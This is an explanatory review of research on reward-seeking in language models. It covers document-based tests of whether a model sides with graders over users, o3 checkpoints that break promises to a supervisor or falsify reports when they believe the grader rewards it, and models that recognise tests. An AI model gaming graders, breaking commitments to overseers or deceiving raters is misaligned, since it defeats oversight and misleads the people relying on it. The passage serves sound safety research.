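1. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and other documents describing what two authorities want. In one set, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
2. The experimenters train one copy of the model under test on each set.
3. Both copies do the same task, and the experimenters compare how often each one uses double quotation marks.

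If $R$ is the rate of a behaviour $f$, the grader's influence is

$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users do not}) - R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader does not})$$

A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers first convert the rates to log-odds, so that changes are still visible when a behaviour is already very common or very rare.

The authorities' preferences must conflict. In early trials, a model that learned only one authority's preference often assumed that the others shared it. A model that wanted to please users might therefore follow the grader's preference, believing that users agreed with it. The researchers used documents to convey the preferences because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may recognise that it is being tested. In one example, a model chose the users' preference because it expected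 graders to reward that choice.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right authority, except that the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

A further test compared four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less, so the later models had not simply become better at learning from the documents.

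Another experiment tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool it needed to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

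The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so the larger change was the fall to 9%. A developer who saw only the 9% figure would think that training had made the model fairly honest, when it had mostly changed the model's belief about which behavior is rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same widening gap.

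The method could be adapted to rater deception. One copy of a policy would learn that graders reward persuasive answers and users want candid ones, and another would learn the reverse. If a debate-trained policy misled people much more often in the first case than in the second, its honesty would depend on what it had learned about graders. A small difference would not show that the policy was honest, because a policy can learn to invent quotations as a habit and would then do so whatever it had learned about graders. The method therefore complements counts of misled raters but cannot replace them. The results come from coding tasks and a single o3 training run, so they don't show how strong the tendency is in conversation or after safety training.

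### Why reward-seeking spreads across training environments

Højmark and colleagues' results do not establish why the dependence on the grader grew. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as figuring out what earns reward.

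As a simplified example, suppose a policy starts with a 1% chance of using a trick that works in only one environment and a 0.001% chance of asking what the grader wants, which works everywhere. Each update multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by $e^{0.01}$, and there are 1,000 updates. If they all take place in one environment, both weights grow by a factor of about 22,000, so the trick remains 1,000 times more likely than the general strategy and comes to dominate. If the updates are spread evenly over 50 environments, each local trick gets 20 updates and its weight grows by only 22%. The general strategy gets all 1,000 updates, and its share reaches about 18%, compared with 1% for the local trick.

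An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the similar conclusion that enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominate, no matter how unlikely it was at the start.

Real training may not follow this prediction exactly, because local tricks may also transfer and some environments may penalise thinking about the grader. But the prediction matters to anyone hoping to remove manipulation by training on more scenarios in which manipulation fails. The added variety may teach the policy to be honest, or to work out what each rater can check. Ordinary behavioural tests measure how common a trait is at one moment. Measuring the pressures behind the trait could show whether a new procedure has removed the cause or whether the trait will keep growing.

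### Theorems and tests

Arguing from incentives is attractive mainly because a theorem can cover situations that nobody has tested. The MONA theorem, for example, rules out a motive to influence later rewards wherever its assumptions hold, whereas the $3/n$ bound never reaches zero.

However, a policy can learn behaviors that the reward does not depend on. In a toy simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait that was merely correlated with quality also spread. Suppose a procedure rewards only correct answers, and a policy's confident answers are more often correct. Training may then make the policy more confident in general, which would make its remaining wrong answers more convincing. Habits from earlier training can also persist after the reward that produced them is removed.

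Behavioural tests can detect both problems because they measure what the policy does. But an honest model and a competent reward-seeker behave identically whenever the test rewards honesty, which is the best objection to relying on these tests. As Højmark and colleagues point out, more training may not help either, since a reward-seeker that correctly predicts how it will be graded does nothing for training to penalise. Researchers at OpenAI found that, by the end of a training run without safety training, elaborate reasoning about how a test might be scored sometimes made it hard to tell even whether the model knew it was being tested.

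The weight given to behavioural tests and to arguments about the reward should depend on the policy. The small models in most experiments on rater deception probably have little ability to detect that they are being tested, so their behaviour is better evidence than a theorem whose assumptions real raters may violate. If a model reasons about its graders, evidence about the reward should count for more relative to a test that finds no manipulation.

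If a model manipulates evaluators even though a theorem seemed to rule out any incentive to do so, training it further can help explain why. If the manipulation is a leftover habit that the reward no longer favours, it should stay level or fade. If it grows, the reward still favours it, either directly or through some trait that accompanies it. Comparing the rewards for matched honest and misleading replies would help show which.
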